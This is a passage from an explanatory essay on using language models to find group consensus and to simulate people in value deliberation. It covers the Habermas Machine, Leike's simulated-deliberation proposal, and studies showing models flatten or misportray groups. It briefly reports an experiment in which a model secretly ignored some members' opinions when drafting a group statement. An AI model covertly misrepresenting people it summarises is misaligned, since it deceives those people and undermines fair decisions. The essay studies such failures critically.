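OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, so someone whose ranking led to a proposed rule had no chance to say whether OpenAI had understood her. It also acknowledges that it would have to go back and ask participants to find out what they really wanted. It did release the data, so other researchers can look for the disagreements it set aside. In a later article, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in such exercises.

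### Drafting a statement for the group

Polis can only rank statements that people write. A language model can write new ones, including compromises that nobody in the group had thought of. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, a 2022 paper by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a model trained to do this. The researchers also tested what happened when the model secretly ignored some members' opinions while writing the group's statement. Those members were more likely to reject the result. People can therefore notice when a statement leaves them out, at least in a small group where they read it soon after giving their opinions.

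Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this into what they call the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. It works in rounds:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
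3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
6. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the predicted rankings decide among those.

The prediction in step 3 gives a lone dissenter little power. If four of five people would rank the same draft first, any rule that follows the majority will choose it, whatever the model predicts about the fifth. Her influence comes mainly from her written criticism, which can change the drafts.

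Suppose the first statement says that the care AI should tell the family when a patient's drinking puts him at risk. One member objects that some families would throw the patient out. A revised statement might add "unless contact with the family would itself endanger him", which makes an exception for such cases. It might instead add "while respecting his privacy as far as possible", which mentions her concern but would barely change what the AI does. Either revision might win more support than the first statement.

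More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. According to Google DeepMind's summary of the paper, they preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views often moved closer together afterwards. The researchers also measured whose opinions the statements reflected, using text embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. They found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while still respecting the majority. They repeated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

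That is encouraging, since a system that wrote up only the majority's view would have failed this test. But an embedding measures similarity of meaning, so the empty promise about privacy might move the care statement almost as close to the dissenter's opinion as the exception would. A better test would be to ask the objectors whether the statement would change any decision they cared about.

Convergence is also hard to interpret. A member may move towards the group because she finds the statement persuasive, or only because it is fluent and is presented as everyone's view. Deliberative polls use a control group to separate such changes from ordinary wavering, and they don't give participants a consensus to react to.

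Critics have mostly questioned the machine's purpose. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound, but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. If group members send their objections to a machine, they don't have to explain them to one another, and a majority that reads a polite compromise may not know how angry the minority was.

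Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, argue that people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need fair and transparent procedures to settle their conflicts. They warn that language models that summarise opinions, combine them, or predict how people would vote could displace such procedures. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions, but think the models could help citizens find information and organise. In the August 2025 essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, members of the Habermas Machine team are more hopeful. They suggest that AI mediation could let more people deliberate on equal terms, but accept that the method still needs technical, empirical and theoretical work.

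A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that people must be able to trace an outcome back to the deliberation that produced it. The Habermas Machine partly meets this requirement, because a member can compare her opinion and criticism with the final statement and reject it if it misrepresents her. But unless the organisers also show her the losing drafts and her predicted rankings, she can't tell whether a wrong prediction counted against a draft she would have preferred.

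### Imitating people who aren't there

The Habermas Machine needs every member to write an opinion on every question. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (March 2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed skipping this step for most questions. The essay is subtitled "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models".

His starting point is cost. A real group of randomly chosen citizens costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run, so nobody can convene one for each of the millions of value questions a chatbot meets. Leike would instead record some real deliberations and train a language model to imitate them:

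1. Developers collect questions about values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. They hire people with varied backgrounds to discuss these questions, with AI assistants to supply facts. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shaped their views.
3. They train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
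4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds hold a simulated discussion, and a rule combines their conclusions.

Leike asks for personal histories because people of the same age, sex or income often disagree. He wants real people to keep making important decisions, and offers the simulation as a cheap approximation of human deliberation, not a replacement for it.

Leike imagines a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that would let a user challenge the answer by starting a simulated discussion of whether it was appropriate. The user could read the discussion and join in. If the simulated group rejected the answer, the developers could send the case to human reviewers and use it in training. Anyone could also describe their background, add a simulated version of themselves to the group, and check whether it represented their views.

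This would let a misrepresented user find and correct an error, but only if she knew there was something to challenge. The patient in the care example might never see the discussion that led the system to phone his daughter. Even if he added an accurate version of himself, it would be one participant among many.

Leike considers three ways for the simulated people to reach a conclusion, and each treats dissenters differently. They could debate until they found a compromise. They could vote, though he notes that ordinary voting tends to neglect a minority's strongly held views. Or they could use quadratic voting, which gives each person a fixed budget of credits. Casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits. If seventy people each spend 1 credit on telling the family, they cast 70 votes. If thirty each spend 9 credits on silence, they cast 90 votes and win, but have fewer credits left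 for other questions. Real voters might secretly trade votes, but Leike points out that designers can stop simulated voters from doing so.

But in a real quadratic vote, people show how much they care by giving up influence on other issues. In a simulation, the model has to estimate how much each person would spend. If it underestimates how much the thirty value privacy, and has each of them spend 4 credits instead of 9, they cast 60 votes and lose.

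Leike also suggests that designers could make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people are, though he recognizes that this would make the imitation less faithful. The danger to a dissenter is greater than that suggests, because her simulated version would give in where she wouldn't, and the transcript would record an agreement.

Leike's proposal infers much less than coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would. He writes that implementing CEV would require the simulated people to revise their views over time, as people might with more knowledge and reflection. He wants to represent people as they are now, and to record new deliberations when real people change their minds. Moral progress would then be no faster than humans make it, which he counts as a disadvantage, but developers could keep checking the simulation against living people. He recommends doing this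 continually for some of its results, and repeating simulated discussions with different participants to see whether the conclusion holds.

He lists several weaknesses, including stereotypes that language models learn from their training text, the difficulty of simulating a change of mind, and poor performance on very unusual views. The last matters most here because people with unusual views are the most likely to dissent.

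### Do simulated people disagree enough?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models misportrayed groups: a model answering as a member of a group may sound more like an outsider's idea of that group than like its members. The models also flattened groups, giving answers that varied less than the members' own.

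Wang and colleagues trace both problems to the way developers train the models. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so what a model learns about blind people, for example, comes partly from sighted people writing about them. Training also rewards a model for predicting likely words, which favours a group's most typical answer over its range of answers. The researchers therefore expect newer models to have the same problems if developers train them the same way. The models they tested are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

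*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), by James Bisbee and colleagues, found a similar lack of variety when ChatGPT answered questions from a long-running American election survey in the role of different respondents. Its answers were close to the real ones on average but varied less.

A simulation can get the average right and still lose half the dissenters, so comparing averages would not reveal the error. Suppose people's attitudes to telling the family follow a bell curve, and the 30% who object are those more than about half a standard deviation to one side of the average. If the simulation has the correct average but only half the spread, the same cut-off is just over one standard deviation from the average, and only 15% of the simulated people object.

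Detailed information about each individual seems to help. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The simulations' accuracy also varied less across racial and ideological groups than it did when they were based on demographic descriptions.

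Scoring a simulation this way is fair, because a prediction shouldn't have to be more consistent than the person it describes. But a simulation can score well and still get every dissenter wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 people say yes to telling the family, 30 say no, and people repeat their own answers 82% of the time. A program that answers "yes" for everybody matches 70% of them, and dividing that by 82% gives a score of about 85%. This is the same score as the interview-based simulations, although the program is wrong about all 30 objectors.

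Park and colleagues' simulations didn't necessarily make that mistake. Their figure covers many questions, and the simulations based on interviews were more accurate than those based on demographic descriptions, which suggests that the interviews provided information about individuals. Designers who want to use such simulations in place of a vote should report accuracy separately for the people who gave the less common answer to each question. They should also compare the simulated and real splits in opinion, because errors about individuals can cancel out in the total or all skew it in the same direction.

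Someone who has been interviewed can read her simulated answers and mark the wrong ones, and Leike proposes having participants rate how well the model represents them. Nobody can make these corrections for a person the researchers never interviewed. Leike hopes the model could represent even people with combinations of traits that no participant has, such as an Asian transgender man born in Sweden in the 1950s who likes Greg Egan's novels. Judging by Wang and colleagues' evidence, a model is likely to fall back on what other people have written about such a person.

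Simulation is easiest to justify when designers have too many questions to ask or too little time to ask them. The care AI has perhaps a few thousand patients and one question about drinking, which it could ask each of them on the first day. A prediction that this patient would agree to the call may be right 85% of the time, but the AI can ask him directly.
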